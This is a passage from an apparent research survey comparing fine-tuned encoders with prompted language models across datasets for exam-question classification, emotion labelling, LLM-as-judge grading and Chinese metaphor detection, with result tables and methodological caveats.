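
The need for several test sets probably does carry over. Boglioni and colleagues said they used inference because other tasks lack dedicated out-of-distribution test sets, but the Utah team tested SQuAD-trained models on more than a dozen other datasets. So someone could repeat the partial-correlation experiment on reading comprehension.

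### Classifying exam questions

Testing on other tasks can show whether the difference between fine-tuned and prompted models is specific to reading comprehension. Classification is useful for this because the wording of an answer cannot affect the score.

*Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* compares BERT with OpenAI's GPT-5 at sorting exam questions into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which rank thinking skills from remembering to creating. The five datasets contain 4,179 questions in total. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 1, averaged over the levels and weighted by the number of questions in each, and names each dataset after its first creator. The last column shows results for a prompt that includes up to ten hand-picked examples per level and a list of typical verbs.

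| Test dataset | BERT trained on the same dataset | BERT trained on another dataset (average of four) | GPT-5, zero-shot | GPT-5, examples and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahya | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Sangodiah | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Mohammed | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Gani | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Scaria | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

GPT-5, prompted without examples, beat BERT in 19 of the 20 cases where BERT had trained on a different dataset. In the other case, BERT trained on the Sangodiah questions scored 0.76 on the Gani questions, and GPT-5 scored 0.75. When BERT was trained and tested on the same dataset, it beat GPT-5 on four datasets and tied on the fifth.

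The last column does not test transfer, because the examples and verbs came from the test dataset. The researchers also report that GPT-5 classified all the questions in each dataset, so the test probably included the examples in its prompt. The Mohammed dataset has only 126 questions, and the prompt could contain up to 60 of them.

Teachers often disagree about which level a question belongs to. A BERT model trained on one dataset learns the judgments of the people who labelled it, which may not match the labels in another dataset. Readers usually agree more on the answer to a question about a passage, so training on a different dataset may do less harm in reading comprehension.

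### Recognising emotions in ten datasets

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which models labelled social-media texts as joy, sadness, anger or fear in ten datasets covering five languages. The fine-tuned models were two multilingual encoders, XLM-EMO and tabularisai. The prompted systems included OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and several decision models, which take a question with a list of options and return a probability for each option.

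The three best zero-shot systems averaged about 1 point of F1 below an encoder fine-tuned on the target dataset and 8 to 15 points above encoders fine-tuned on another dataset. The ranking was the same in the exam study, but the gap between prompting and training on the target data was larger there.

The two approaches nearly tied on average, but on single datasets either could win by up to 22 points, so the average is a poor predictor of the result on any one dataset. Fine-tuning won by a wide margin only on GoEmotions, the largest dataset. The average is also uncertain, because the data cannot rule out a true gap of 4 or 5 points in favour of fine-tuning.

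Piccolo and colleagues also estimated whether their results would hold on datasets other than the ten they tested. They treated the ten as a sample from a larger population and used a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the true difference between two systems to vary across datasets. By this analysis, the advantage of the zero-shot systems over tabularisai models trained on another dataset should hold on new datasets. The zero-shot systems' advantage over XLM-EMO was statistically significant on the datasets they tested but might not extend to others. Few of the question-answering studies distinguish a difference on the datasets tested from one that should hold on new datasets.

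### Language models as judges of text

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' writing. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-based models on about 100,000 answers in English, Spanish and Basque, machine-graded from 1 to 5. They tested the models on RECON, which was created with the same procedure as the training data, and on FLASK, which people had scored. The table shows the correlation between each model's scores and the reference scores for English texts, where 1 is perfect.

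| Model | Preparation | RECON (similar to training data) | FLASK (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Zero-shot | 0.526 | 0.301 |
| 8 billion parameters | Fine-tuned | 0.841 | 0.393 |
| 70 billion parameters | Zero-shot | 0.803 | 0.594 |
| 70 billion parameters | Fine-tuned | 0.900 | 0.440 |
| GPT-5.2 | Zero-shot | 0.844 | 0.684 |

Fine-tuning improved both models on the familiar test. On the unfamiliar one, it helped the small model and hurt the large one, and both fine-tuned models did worse than the large model without fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the small model could not grade well without training, while the large model already graded well and training biased its scores. With each pass over the training data, the large model gave the top score of 5 more often.

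The size of the loss is uncertain. Another table in the same paper lists the 70-billion-parameter model's zero-shot correlation on English FLASK as 0.524 instead of 0.594, which would reduce the loss from about 0.15 to 0.08. It is more certain that the correlation fell after fine-tuning, since the large model's correlation also fell in Spanish and Basque. Some of the loss may come from the change of graders, because a language model gave the training scores and people gave the FLASK scores.

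### Chinese metaphors, where fine-tuning won on average

Prompting does not always transfer better than fine-tuning. Wu and Liu (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Stability of Expert-Informed Skill Prompting and Fine-Tuning*, trained models on the CMRE dataset to decide whether a Chinese sentence contains a metaphor, then tested them on two others, CCIME and CMC. They used a Chinese BERT-style encoder and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. They ran Qwen fine-tuned, with a plain zero-shot prompt, and with a longer prompt that sets out a six-step procedure based on linguists' methods. The scores are F1 averaged over the two labels.

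| Model | CMRE (training dataset) | CCIME | CMC | Average of CCIME and CMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, fine-tuned | 91.8 | 76.7 | 84.7 | 80.7 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 91.2 | 76.8 | 90.3 | 83.5 |
| Qwen, plain prompt | 81.9 | 66.7 | 90.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen, six-step prompt | 79.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 82.9 |

On average across the two unfamiliar datasets, fine-tuned Qwen did best, and even the small encoder beat Qwen with a plain prompt. But Qwen with the plain prompt was 10 points behind its fine-tuned version on CCIME and half a point ahead on CMC.

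The labelling rules explain some of this. CCIME counts similes and exaggerations as non-metaphorical, while CMRE counts some similes as metaphors. With the six-step prompt, Qwen called fewer sentences metaphors. That suited CCIME, where its score rose by 16 points, but on CMC Qwen missed many real metaphors and its score fell by almost 8 points. A developer who tested the longer prompt only on CCIME would have adopted it and then done worse on CMC.
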